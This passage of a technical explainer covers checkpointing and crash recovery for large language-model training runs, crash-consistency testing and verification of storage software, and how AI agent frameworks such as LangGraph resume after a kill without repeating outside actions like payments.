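Meta reports spending more than 90% of the time on useful training. If each save had taken 60 seconds, saving and redoing lost work would have used up the other 10%, leaving no time for restarts, so Meta's saves were probably faster. The total loss, including restarts, was less than 17 minutes per interruption.

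In *Checkmate*, Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate how much GPU time other intervals would have wasted. If Meta had saved every 30 minutes, as in some of its earlier work, each failure would have meant repeating 15 minutes of work on average. On 16,384 GPUs, that is 4,096 GPU-hours per failure and 1.7 million over the whole period, about 8% of the total. Even at the best interval they found, the waste would have exceeded 300,000 GPU-hours.

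Larger jobs fail more often because they have more parts that can break. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two clusters at Meta, found a failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. It projected one every 1.8 hours on 16,384 GPUs and one every 14 minutes on 131,072. The Llama 3 run failed less often than the 16,384-GPU projection. At the 14-minute rate, the formula gives a loss of 11% even if each save takes only five seconds. With 60-second saves it gives 38%, although the approximation is no longer reliable for saves that long relative to the time between failures.

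### A real run compared with the rule

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes 55 days of measurements from a cluster of 504 GPUs that trained a language model called Solar Open. Runs ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average, and a save took an estimated 18 seconds. For these figures, the rule gives an interval of 45 minutes between saves. In the longest phase of training, the job saved every 133.5 minutes, about three times that interval, and lost 2.2% of its time instead of the minimum 1.3%. In the final phase it saved every 81.5 minutes, and its loss was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

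On average, each of the 23 abnormal endings destroyed 0.98 hours of work. Some unexpected failures destroyed two or three hours, but operators who stopped the job just after a save lost only three to six minutes. A person stopping a computation can therefore avoid most of the loss by waiting for the next save, unless it has to stop immediately.

Restarting was also slow. Loading the checkpoint and the training data took a median of 31 minutes, or about 0.9% of the time between failures, while saving checkpoints took only 0.2%. The job needed 60 of the cluster's 63 machines at once, and only four of 12 series of automatic retries got training going again.

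The rule also assumes that the program detects a failure immediately. A memory error may corrupt the computation long before a routine check finds it, and by then the latest checkpoint may contain the damage. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), late detection adds to the loss but doesn't change the best interval. Saxena and colleagues find instead that the interval should be slightly longer than the detection delay. But their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so the delay becomes zero once the interval exceeds it. This makes long intervals look better than they are.

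Either way, the program has to keep older checkpoints so it can go back to one saved before the error. Saxena and colleagues add that a failure during a save can spoil the newest checkpoint, which is a reason to keep more than one even when the program detects errors quickly.

### What a training checkpoint has to contain

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training iteration, the machines run a batch of text through the model and calculate gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. A part of the program called the optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights.

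Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, set a strict standard for recovery, under which every completed iteration has to produce the same weights and the same error as it would have without the failure. They warn that small deviations can steer training toward a different result and are hard to diagnose. To meet this standard, a checkpoint needs:

- the weights
- the optimizer's state, such as running averages of past gradients
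- the place in the schedule that sets how large each update is
- the state of the random-number generators
- the position in the training data

If a checkpoint omits the position in the training data, the new process may repeat or skip some text. The optimizer's state makes checkpoints large. With the widely used Adam optimizer, it takes up six times as much GPU memory as the weights, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

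Engineers at ByteDance sometimes go back several iterations on purpose after changing their training code, to check that the model's error follows the same curve as before, down to the last bit.

A checkpoint can leave out whatever a new process can rebuild, such as memory buffers and the connections between GPUs, but the time spent rebuilding them adds to R.

### Getting one consistent state from many machines

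A large model's state is split across machines, and each saves its own part, called a shard. In the Solar Open run, the machines together wrote about 1.3 terabytes per checkpoint. All the shards in a checkpoint have to come from the same iteration, because a mix of shards from iterations 1,000 and 1,001 would form a model that never existed during training.

In large training jobs, the machines exchange gradients in every iteration, and none can continue until the exchange is complete. This gives them a natural moment to save. If every machine saves its shard of the state after the same update, the shards form a consistent checkpoint. If a kill interrupts the save, the job has to go back to the last checkpoint whose shards are all complete.

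Many other distributed programs never pause all their machines at once. Suppose one machine saves its state before sending a message and another saves its state after receiving it. The combined snapshot then shows the message as received but never sent. K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport solved this in 1985 with marker messages. A machine saves its state and immediately sends a marker to each machine it communicates with. A machine that receives its first marker does the same. It also records any later messages on each of its other connections until a marker arrives on that connection, because those messages were on their way when the snapshot began. The method works as long as each connection delivers messages in order.

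A kill in the middle of an update leaves some weights new and others old, which is a problem for systems that try to reuse what is still in memory. To handle this, Kim and colleagues' system, Leto, divides each update into small chunks and commits each chunk together with parity, spare data from which it can reconstruct damaged memory. After a kill, each machine continues from its last committed chunk.

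The test killed one process in the middle of an update every ten iterations and then made parts of the memory unreadable. Without the chunk-by-chunk commits, the parity no longer matched the half-updated weights. The model's error began to diverge at the next iteration, and then the calculation stopped producing valid numbers. With the commits, the error after every kill matched that of an uninterrupted run.

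### Making each save cheaper

In the simplest method, training pauses until the whole checkpoint has reached storage. With asynchronous checkpointing, training pauses only while the program copies the state from the GPUs into ordinary memory, then continues while the program writes the copy to storage. Only the pause counts as C. Saxena and colleagues note that in large systems the complete save can take several minutes, but the pause typically lasts seconds.

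Asynchronous saving works less well if the program saves very often, because one write has to finish before the next save begins. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small language model on four machines, where an iteration normally took 1.77 seconds, and saved after every iteration. Pausing for each save made training take 9.5 times as long, and saving asynchronously reduced that only to 8.45 times. When each machine wrote only its own shard, training still took 3.5 times as long.

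In-memory checkpointing avoids slow storage by keeping the copies in the memory of other machines in the cluster. Wang, Jia and colleagues, in *Gemini*, introduced an influential version in 2023. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, refines it. Machines exchange copies of their shards while the network would otherwise be idle, and the optimizer waits only until each machine has saved its own shard. Wan and colleagues compared three methods, saving after every iteration:

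| Method | Pause, 70-billion-weight model on 2,048 GPUs | Speed compared with no saving | Pause, 256-billion-weight model on 16,384 GPUs | Speed compared with no saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary save | 6.77 seconds | 40% | 12.98 seconds | 43% |
| Gemini's method | 1.84 seconds | 70% | 0.18 seconds | 97% |
| ByteRobust | 0.04 seconds | 99% | 0.02 seconds | 99% |

Gemini's method barely slowed training in the larger test. In the smaller one, on a cluster with 12 training machines, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that it made training take up to 3.47 times as long. The slowdown evidently depends a great deal on the model and the cluster, so a result from one setup is a poor guide to another.

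ByteDance used ByteRobust in a three-month training job on 9,600 GPUs and spent up to 97% of the time on productive training. Low-overhead checkpoints contributed to this, as did ByteRobust's fast fault detection and the spare machines it keeps ready.

Copies in memory disappear if the machines holding them lose power. ByteRobust sometimes removes a whole group of machines from a job when it can't tell which one is faulty, so it keeps each backup outside the original's group. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent checkpoints of recent changes in the memory of the same machine and its neighbors, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. A complete save took less than ten seconds for models with up to 40 billion weights. After a power failure across the whole cluster, a job using TierCheck would have to go back to the older, full checkpoint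 in remote storage.

### Saving the state after the failure

Another approach is to save state only after a failure. Many training jobs run several copies of the model side by side, each on different data, and the copies have identical weights after every update. If one fails, the others still have the current state. *Just-In-Time Checkpointing* (Gupta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Microsoft in which the surviving machines write a checkpoint once they detect the failure. The job then repeats about one iteration instead of half a checkpoint interval. The restarted job has to make sure that all its machines load state from the same iteration, because some may have finished an update that others had not, according to course slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

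Just-in-time checkpointing needs a surviving copy of all of a job's state, including the optimizer's. Many large jobs save memory by dividing the optimizer's state among machines without duplicates, and Kim and colleagues note that the method can't work for those jobs. It also fails if an operator kills every process at once, because none is left to write the checkpoint.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, Checkmate, keeps an up-to-date copy of the training state on separate, cheaper machines without GPUs. Gradients already cross the network in every iteration, so the network switches can send duplicates to these machines, which apply the same updates as the GPUs. In tests with 12 training machines and four of the cheaper ones, training ran about as fast as with no checkpoints at all. Checkmate saved 5 to 34.5 times as often as the systems they compared it with, which reduced the repeated work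 per failure by 80% to 97.1%. Projecting from this small cluster, they estimate that Checkmate would have cut the waste in training Llama 3 from over 300,000 GPU-hours to 4,367, while using 166,000 hours on the cheaper machines. The design requires programmable network switches.

Leto keeps the state on the same machine but in memory owned by a separate program, so the weights survive when the training process dies. This is the same separation of process and data that let eBid restart its components in under a second. Leto also keeps a second training process ready to take over.

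Kim and colleagues trained a model on 64 GPUs and caused a failure every ten minutes. They compared Leto with an improved version of Gemini that also keeps processes ready on spare machines:

| | Improved Gemini | Leto |
|---|---|---|
| Starting processes and loading state | 35 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Repeating lost work | 53 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Share of time spent on productive training | 80.5% | 91.0% |

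These failures all left the hardware usable, which is the case Leto handles. The share of such failures varies in practice. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, but 73% in a study of a 256-GPU cluster. When the hardware is unusable, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints.

### Why training is the easy case

A training job's checkpoint contains almost everything the job changes. If a kill destroys ten minutes of work, the new process loads the saved weights and repeats those iterations. Nobody outside the job has seen the first attempt, so repeating it duplicates nothing. If the job never restarts, the last complete checkpoint is still usable for most purposes, and only the computation since then is lost.

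A large training run has some outside effects, which are expensive or inconvenient but don't make the restored state wrong. Storage use on the Solar Open cluster grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because checkpoints accumulated. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that when tens of thousands of GPUs pause or stop together, the data center's power use can change by tens of megawatts in an instant, which strains the power grid. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* describes a high-priority job on 1,024 GPUs that failed and went back into the queue 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times.

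The Young–Daly rule is a poor guide for the billing agent. It trades some repeated work for fewer saves, which makes sense when repeating a minute of work only takes another minute. The agent can save its conversation and tool results, but restoring a checkpoint from before it charged customer B doesn't undo the charge, and repeating the work may charge B again. An agent therefore has to time its saves around its outside actions, however rarely its machine fails, for example by saving an idempotency key before each charge.

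## How can anyone tell that recovery works at every crash point?

All the methods described so far depend on code that runs only after something has gone wrong. Programmers often test this code by crashing the program a few times and checking that it recovers, but this covers few of the points where a crash can happen. Gatla and colleagues exposed the flaws in e2fsck by interrupting it after every 512 bytes it wrote.

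Killing a program at random moments rarely reveals a bug that depends on timing. Suppose the billing agent runs for ten seconds and has a bug that appears only if it is killed within a particular five-millisecond window. Each random kill has a one in 2,000 chance of hitting that window, so a tester would need about 6,000 kills for a 95% chance of hitting it.

Power failures are harder still to test, because the operating system may write changes to disk in a different order than the program made them. If a program has made 20 changes since it last called fsync, and each may or may not have reached the disk, there are 2²⁰ possible results, or about a million. Killing only the process produces at most 21 of them, because the operating system keeps every change the process made before it died. A program can therefore survive thousands of SIGKILL tests and still lose data in a power failure.

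### Replacing a file safely

Many programs update a file by writing a new version and then swapping it in. Suppose the billing agent keeps its list of charges in a file and needs to add customer B:

1. It writes the complete new list to a temporary file.
2. It calls fsync on the temporary file.
3. It renames the temporary file to the list's usual name, which replaces the old list.
4. It calls fsync on the directory, the part of the disk that records which name belongs to which file.

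| Moment of the power failure | What the restarted agent finds |
|---|---|
| During step 1 or 2 | The old list, and perhaps an incomplete temporary file |
| Between steps 3 and 4 | Either the old list or the new one |
| After step 4 | The new list |
| After step 3, if the agent skipped step 2 | Possibly an empty or garbled list, with the old one gone |

Skipping step 4 is less destructive, but the old list may reappear after the agent has reported that it saved B's charge.

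A programmer who skips a step may never notice, because some file systems happen to write data in a safe order anyway. Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, tested six Linux file systems in 16 configurations and found that the guarantees varied widely, even between settings of the same file system. In 2009, ext4's developers began delaying some writes to improve speed. Renames could then reach the disk before the new data did, and many users lost files. Many file systems now detect such renames and write the data first.

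### Bugs that real systems had

Bugs in rarely used code can take down large systems. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, affecting all or most users. The software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly in 92% of the catastrophic failures, compared with 25% of the others.

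Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the code meant to handle the error ignored it, shut down the whole system unnecessarily, or contained only a note to finish the code later. In another 23%, running the faulty code once in a test would have exposed the bug. In one MapReduce bug, the code for handling a restart of the program that assigns work only logged a message, so jobs hung. A user reported having to log in to 4,000 machines to kill the leftover processes.

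These systems had already been tested extensively, including with deliberately injected errors, so the sample consists of what that testing missed. It also excludes errors the software handled correctly, so it doesn't show how often error handling fails.

Gao, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, looked specifically at recovery. They analyzed 103 bugs in Cassandra, HBase, MapReduce and ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate their work:

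| Cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saved data missing or badly managed | 17 | A finished job deletes its files and crashes before reporting that it is done, so its replacement starts without them |
| Crash or restart not noticed in time | 18 | A manager restarts so quickly that other programs don't realize it has lost its list of jobs |
| Wrong conclusion about the state after a crash | 17 | A restarted machine counts old votes and makes itself leader |
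| Incorrect repair | 29 | A dead worker's ID stays on a list, which prevents its replacement from committing the task |
| Conflict between recovery and other work | 22 | Two recovery procedures handle the same dead server and assign its data twice |

In 15 cases, another crash during or just before recovery triggered the bug. For example, an HBase server locked a crashed server's data to take it over, then crashed too, and the data stayed locked forever. A lease of the kind Candea and Fox require would have expired and released the data.

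Only 32 of the 103 bugs could be triggered by crashing a machine while the system was in a settled state. Another 53 required the machine to crash at a particular point in its own work, and for the remaining 18, the timing depended on what other machines were doing. Gao and colleagues therefore expect random crashes to be a poor way to find such bugs.

The fixes were unreliable too. Twelve were incomplete, and six of those only made the bug less likely. In one case, MapReduce wrote two files that it needed for recovery and could crash after writing only the first. The developers moved the two writes closer together, which made such a crash less likely but still possible.

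The tests can be small, so a tester mainly needs a way to choose the right crash points. In the 2018 study, 97% of the bugs needed no more than four machines, and 87% needed at most three crashes and one restart. Yuan and colleagues found that a unit test, a short test of one part of a program, could reproduce 77% of the failures they studied.

### Constructing the possible crash states

One way is to run a program once, record everything it does to its files, and construct the states that a crash could have left. ALICE, a tool by Pillai and colleagues, does this in four steps:

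1. It records the program's calls to the operating system, such as writes and renames.
2. It splits them into smaller changes and uses a model of a file system to work out which changes could reach the disk without which others.
3. It builds sets of files that could exist after a crash.
4. It starts the program on each set and runs a checker, a script that decides whether the result is acceptable.

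The checker sometimes has to accept more than one result. Suppose a test adds an entry to a database and prints "Done" when the database reports success. If the crash came after "Done", the entry must be there. If it came earlier, the entry may be present or absent, but it must not be damaged.

ALICE avoids the million combinations by testing a few kinds of state. It applies the program's changes up to each call in turn, and it also applies individual calls only partly. For each pair of calls, it applies everything up to the later one except the earlier one. For 20 calls, there are only 190 such pairs. Each state breaks one assumption about order or completeness, so a failure can be traced to its cause. However, ALICE can miss bugs that require a more complicated combination.

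The researchers tested 11 widely used applications and found 60 places in the code where correct recovery depended on file-system behavior that is not guaranteed. Of these, twelve could lose data and five could produce wrong results without reporting an error. In the researchers' models of real file systems, 17 of the 60 could cause failures on ext4 in its usual mode and 31 could on Btrfs. The rest would matter only on other or future file systems.

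Databases did comparatively well. SQLite had no such weaknesses when it used a write-ahead log, and PostgreSQL had one, which its developers had already documented. But several applications that carefully repaired their main data did not handle garbage at the end of the log. In LevelDB, a crash while adding to the log could leave an entry that should not exist, and a user who tried to read it got an error.

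ALICE takes the file system's behavior as given, but file systems also have crash bugs. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (Mohan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) examines 26 such bugs that users reported in Linux over five years. Testers could reproduce 24 of them with three or fewer operations on an empty file system, and all 26 involved a crash just after fsync or a similar call. These findings suggested testing every short sequence of operations within certain limits.

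Their program ACE generates the sequences. A second program, CrashMonkey, runs each one, simulates a power failure after each fsync, lets the file system recover, and checks that everything saved before the failure is still there. The researchers ran 3.37 million sequences in two days on 780 virtual machines. They estimated that renting the machines would cost about $861 for each file system tested.

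The tools reproduced 24 of the 26 known bugs and found ten new ones, eight in Btrfs and two in F2FS, a file system for flash storage. Seven of the new bugs had been in Linux since 2014. One new bug broke the rename method described above, so Btrfs could lose both the old file and its replacement. It appeared only if the program had also called fsync on an unrelated file in the same directory, which a person writing tests by hand would be unlikely to try.

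The researchers found no new bugs in ext4 or XFS, but they tested those file systems only with sequences of one or two operations. CrashMonkey also does not test crashes in the middle of an operation, and ACE does not generate the long sequences or full disks that some bugs require. Raising the limits soon takes a lot of computation because, as the survey *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026) points out, both the possible crash states and the states a system can reach multiply.

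*On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* (2025) extends these tests to several layers of storage software at once. It describes VFAULT, which constructs crash states for everything from the application down to an emulated storage device. The prototype covers six application scenarios on a single machine, and distributed systems remain future work.

A tester has to restore the system before trying each new crash, so faster ways of returning to an earlier state could also help. *Themis* (Son, 2026) runs Linux on top of a program that controls its memory, disk and clock, and can undo a test's changes in nine microseconds. It does not yet test crashes, and Son has not used it to find a previously unknown bug. Son proposes combining crashes with clock changes and damaged data in future work.

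### Killing live systems on purpose

Chaos engineering means deliberately causing failures in a running system, often the one that serves real customers. Netflix popularized it in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were available to respond.

A live test covers parts of recovery that a simulated disk leaves out. It can show whether the supervisor restarts the right program, whether the remaining servers can handle the extra load, and whether anyone receives an alarm. It also uses the actual configuration, which matters because 23% of the failures in Yuan and colleagues' sample involved a configuration change.

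But the number of kills limits how much a test without failures can prove. If 1,000 random kills cause no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% per kill, at the 95% confidence level. That estimate applies only to kills under similar conditions, so it is little help in predicting what happens when a power cut stops every server at once. A live test can also miss corrupted data if nobody checks for it. In a system that charges customers, a bug may cost someone money before the test reveals it.

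Choosing the moment of the kill makes these tests more efficient. *Common Data Guided Crash Injection for Cloud Systems* (Gao) describes Deminer, which tracks the use of important data during a normal run, predicts where a crash would be dangerous, and then causes crashes there. Deminer found six recovery bugs in ZooKeeper, HBase and HDFS. *Coverage Guided Fault Injection for Cloud Systems* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) instead presents a way to choose crashes and restarts based on how much of the system's code earlier tests have reached. For an agent, the corresponding test is to kill it before and after every tool call.

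### Proving that recovery works

A proof can cover every crash point, including those that no tester thought of. FSCQ, a file system from MIT, was the first with a computer-checked proof that it behaves correctly even if it crashes. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) proves that FSCQ recovers correctly, without losing data, after any sequence of crashes and restarts, including crashes during recovery.

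Ordinary Hoare logic, a standard method for reasoning about programs, describes a piece of code with two conditions. If the first is true before the code runs, the second is true afterward. Crash Hoare logic adds a condition that must hold wherever a crash interrupts the code, and specifies the recovery procedure that runs next. For a group of writes protected by a log, the conditions might be:

- Before: the disk contains the old data.
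- After: the disk contains the new data.
- After a crash and recovery: the disk contains all of the old data or all of the new data.

Once the researchers have proved this for the log, they can rely on it when proving the code that uses the log, without considering every possible crash inside each write again.

Even so, *Crashmonkey and ACE*, a later version of the CrashMonkey study, reports a crash bug in FSCQ. A proof covers only the specified code and behavior. According to slides by Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, FSCQ relies on unproved software to translate its code into Haskell and then to compile and run it. The proof also depends on assumptions about the disk. If a disk reports that it has saved data when it hasn't, the proof guarantees nothing about that data.

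The other obstacle is the amount of work. Writing the specifications and proofs took much more effort than writing FSCQ itself, though a small team could manage it. FSCQ also has a fairly simple design, whereas ext4 has about 60,000 lines of code. Several of the same researchers verified a faster file system in 2017, but according to *Testing Storage-System Correctness*, the approach is still hard to extend to complex systems that keep changing.

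The survey lists AI-assisted testing among the field's opportunities. AI that writes proofs could remove much of the labor, and a proof checker would reject its mistakes. People would still have to check that the specification describes what they want. Such specifications are also starting to cover more than file systems. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out a machine-checked contract for software that saves and resumes workflows.

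A proof about the billing agent's software would still depend on an assumption about the payment company, such as that it recognizes a repeated idempotency key for at least 24 hours. If that assumption is wrong, customer B can pay twice even when the proved code works correctly.

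## How do AI agents resume after a crash?

A restarted agent has to find out which steps it finished before the crash. The agent harness can save this information as a journal of finished steps or as snapshots of the agent's state. Using a journal is called durable execution. As *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes it, the system records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the system reruns the program, skipping the finished steps and rebuilding the program's state from the record.

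### Replaying a journal

Suppose the billing agent runs under durable execution:

1. The program reaches a step, such as charging customer A, and the system runs it.
2. The system saves the result in the journal, and the program continues.
3. An operator kills the process.
4. A new process runs the program again from the top.
5. At each step that has a result in the journal, the system returns that result without running the step.
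6. At the first step without a result, the system runs the step for real, and the program carries on from there.

If the kill came after B's charge but before the journal had its result, the replay goes like this:

| Step | Journal after the kill | What the replay does |
|---|---|---|
| Charge A | Receipt for A | Returns the receipt |
| Record A's payment | Done | Skips the step |
| Charge B | No result | Sends the charge again |
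| Record B's payment | No result | Runs the step for the first time |

A crash can still happen after an action but before the journal records it. The interrupted step may then run twice, so B's charge still needs an idempotency key. The program can create the key in an earlier step so that the replay returns the same key.

A journal also lets a program wait for a long time without running. On AWS, the system can end the program while it waits and restart it when there is something to do. An agent waiting three weeks for a delivery then holds nothing in memory that a crash could erase.

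Replay works only if the program takes the same path every time. AWS's *Determinism during replay* explains that code outside a step runs again on every replay, so it has to be deterministic, meaning it produces the same values each time. Suppose the billing program reads its list of customers outside a step. It charges A and crashes, and someone adds customer D to the top of the list before the program restarts. The replay reaches D's charge first. If the system matches results to steps by their order, it returns A's receipt for D. The program then charges A again and never charges D.

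Reading the list inside a step prevents this, because the replay gets the saved list. In a series on the theory of durable execution, Vanlightly (2025) separates a program's control flow from its side effects. The control flow has to take the same branches and pass the same arguments every time. Side effects can give different results, but they have to be idempotent or harmless to repeat.

Updating the program can also break replay. If a developer adds a step while the agent is waiting for its delivery, the new code may not match the old journal. Temporal, a widely used durable-execution system, offers versioning for this.

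### Saving snapshots instead

In LangGraph, a developer builds an agent as a graph of nodes, which are functions that call the model, run a tool or do other work. LangGraph runs one or more nodes at a time in rounds called super-steps, and saves a snapshot of the agent's state after each round.

When a LangGraph run resumes, it normally starts again at the beginning of the interrupted node, not at the line where it stopped, according to *Durable execution*, a guide from LangGraph's maker, LangChain. If a node charges B and then records the payment, and the program is killed between the two steps, the charge runs again when the run resumes. Finished nodes don't have to be deterministic, because the restart loads their results instead of replaying them.

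LangChain recommends wrapping each outside action in a "task". LangGraph saves each task's result separately, so a node that restarts can reuse the results of finished tasks. LangChain also advises making the actions idempotent, because a task that started but didn't finish will run again.

The developer can choose when LangGraph saves:

| Setting | When LangGraph saves | What a hard kill can cost |
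|---|---|---|
| exit | When the run ends, fails or pauses for a person | All progress since the run last started |
| async | While the next step is running | A checkpoint that LangGraph had not finished writing |
| sync | Before the next step starts | The step in progress |

### Why the harness has to save the model's answer

Ordinary code usually sends the same request when it runs again from a snapshot, but a language model may generate a different one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that rounding differences in GPUs can change a model's output even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

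If a restored agent asks its model again, the model may write the payment request with a new reference number. The payment company finds no earlier request with that number and treats the payment as new, so each payment looks legitimate in the company's records. When Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a point before a simulated bank transfer, the agent paid twice in every trial. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems with tools' side effects, mostly repeated actions, in all of them.

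The harness can avoid this by saving the model's answer before acting on it. After a crash, it reads the saved request and sends it unchanged. If the harness is killed before it saves the answer, it hasn't sent anything yet, so asking the model again only takes extra time and money.

The harness can also create the idempotency key itself, for example from the run's ID and the step number. The key then stays the same even if the model has to generate its response again. If the new response contains a different payment amount, a service like Stripe rejects the request.

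Restoring a snapshot can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. The service that accepts approvals therefore has to keep its own record of which ones the agent has used.

Zheng and colleagues propose putting a program between the agent and its tools to log every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the new request meant the same thing as a logged one, the program would return the saved response. If they differed, it would block the new request until someone explicitly chose to start a new branch of the task. The researchers tested for the problem but did not test this defense, and they note that the second model could compare requests incorrectly.

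Saving the model's answer also saves any mistakes in it, so an agent that was charging ten times too much would keep doing so after a replay.

### Testing five frameworks

In August 2026, Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, published tests of how five agent frameworks resume. *Resume Means Resume* sets out six properties that a framework should have:

- A restarted run continues from the saved state, without starting over.
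- Each outside action happens at most once, unless someone deliberately starts a new branch.
- If a person goes back and gives a different answer to the same question, the new branch follows the new answer.
- The framework rejects invalid state instead of saving it.
- One approval counts only once.
- Two recoveries from the same saved data make the same decisions about what to run.

A framework could satisfy most of these by never resuming at all, so Khan also requires that runs eventually finish.

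Most of the tests used simple Python functions in place of a model, so that random variation in a model's answers couldn't affect the results. Khan counted the functions' actions separately from the framework's own state, and in the main crash tests kept the count in a database that survived the kill. Khan didn't run every test on every framework.

| Framework | Did finished work run again? | Other results |
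|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | No after a pause for a person, yes after a crash | Saved invalid state without warning and ignored a changed answer |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Yes in one of two designs, as its documentation warns | Followed changed answers and rejected invalid state |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Yes, although its documentation for checkpoints says otherwise | Not tested |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | No, but it could not resume after a crash inside a step | Rejected damaged data |
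| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | No | Rejected altered data |

When Khan restored a CrewAI run from a checkpoint, the framework rebuilt its state from the initial values and ran the finished step again. The step's external action happened twice, but the final state was correct, so the failure was hard to see from inside the framework. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice.

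Khan tested LangGraph by killing the process with SIGKILL after a task had finished and its result was in the database. A new process ran the task again. In another test, Khan killed a two-task run after each of its five writes to the checkpoint store. The restarted run repeated finished work after each of the first four writes, and the fifth write completed the run.

According to LangChain's documentation, nodes that finished successfully don't run again when a run resumes. Khan found this was true when the same process retried after an error, but not after the process died. A developer who tests recovery only by raising errors could therefore miss this fault.

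### One approval, sixteen actions

Agents often pause for approval before doing something risky. In LangGraph, sending a second approval after the run had finished did nothing, as it should. But when two processes resumed the same paused run at once, which could happen if a user's click reaches two servers, both carried out the approved action. This happened in all ten trials with each of two databases. With 16 processes, one approval led to 16 actions in every trial.

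This happens because LangGraph doesn't durably mark the approval as used until the approved step ends, so any process that arrives before then can use it too. When Khan made the step last two seconds, four processes all carried out the action, even when their arrivals were spread over as much as one second. A step that waits for a model's reply could leave the approval usable for much longer.

Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before it starts the step. The database accepts one claim and rejects the others, so the action happened once in every trial. The repair is optional because LangGraph uses the same call to inspect a paused run as to resume it. With the repair on, inspecting a run can use up its approval unless the caller marks the request as an inspection.

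LangGraph mishandled changed answers for a similar reason. When a person went back to a paused step and changed a yes to a no, LangGraph saved the new answer but used the old one. This happened in all 80 runs with two Claude models. Khan proves that a framework can't always distinguish a deliberate second answer from an accidental repeat unless the request includes something that marks the difference. Idempotency keys resolve the same ambiguity for payments.

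Khan then ran the same kind of job on DBOS, a durable-execution system, and DBOS passed every test. After a SIGKILL, it returned the finished step's saved result, and the action happened only once. But it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpointing to respond to an approval. The kill came after DBOS had saved the step's result, so the test didn't cover a crash between the action and the save. External actions run from DBOS still need idempotency keys for that case.

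These tests found the faults in particular versions but didn't measure how often users run into them. The six properties are Khan's own proposal, and a framework's developers may have chosen weaker guarantees on purpose, as LlamaIndex's did.

### What 433 deployed agents lose

An agent can also fail to resume because of how its developers deployed it. In an October 2026 study, Mastouri and colleagues compared LangGraph's documentation with that of Docker, Docker Compose and Kubernetes. They looked for ordinary platform events, such as a restart, that could break something LangGraph needs.

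The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to extract passages and propose conflicts between them. A script checked that every quotation was in the original documentation. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 45 proposed conflicts, rejected 11, and merged the other 34 into 14 obligations for anyone deploying an agent. One obligation is to give LangGraph's server its full 180 seconds to finish work, instead of Docker's default of ten.

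At least one obligation applied to 327 of the 433 systems. The table gives results for some of them, leaving out systems whose code didn't settle the question:

| Obligation | Systems assessed | Systems that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 265 | 99 (37.4%) |
| Saved state survives replacement of the container | 265 | 110 (41.5%) |
| The server has time to finish its work before a kill | 8 | 8 (100%) |
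| Outside resources don't depend on shutdown code for their release | 22 | 14 (63.6%) |
| Something resumes interrupted background runs | 61 | 54 (88.5%) had no mechanism for it |

Of the 99 systems that lost state on a restart, 77 had no persistent storage. The other 22 had it but didn't save the agent's state there. The researchers could assess 56 systems that pause for a person's input, and 23 of those would lose the paused run.

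According to LangChain's guide, developers already have durable execution if they use a checkpointer, the component that saves snapshots. But both code examples on that page use a checkpointer that stores data in memory, so a hard kill erases it. The most common repair Mastouri and colleagues found in developers' code was replacing an in-memory checkpointer with a persistent one.

To finish a job after a crash, a system must resume the run as well as keep its state. Of the 54 systems with no way to resume background runs, 28 kept their state through a restart. According to LangChain's guide, resuming after a failure involves calling the workflow again with the same identifier. If no program or person does that, the saved run stays unfinished in the database.

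### Checking the predictions on running systems

Mastouri and colleagues checked their conclusions from the code by running 12 of the systems and causing seven kinds of event, including restarts, kills and container replacements. They ran each test three times. When a test had to interrupt work in progress, they delayed the model's reply by up to 60 seconds so that the event would occur before the work finished.

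Of 16 predicted failures, 14 occurred. Both exceptions were in one system, whose downloaded container image included safeguards that weren't in its public code. Seven of the eight predicted successes also occurred, and the eighth test was inconclusive. The researchers chose the 12 systems to cover as many obligations as possible, so these results support the method but don't give a failure rate for agents in general. The larger sample is also limited to public LangGraph projects with at least ten GitHub stars.

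The running systems failed in different ways. IdeaGo saved its finished steps, but after a kill its run stayed marked "in progress" and never continued. A research agent had no way to resume, so sending the request again repeated every model call. Two systems on LangGraph's production server resumed after Docker stopped them, and finished 10 to 221 seconds later. Both called the model again for the interrupted step, and a model might write a different request the second time.

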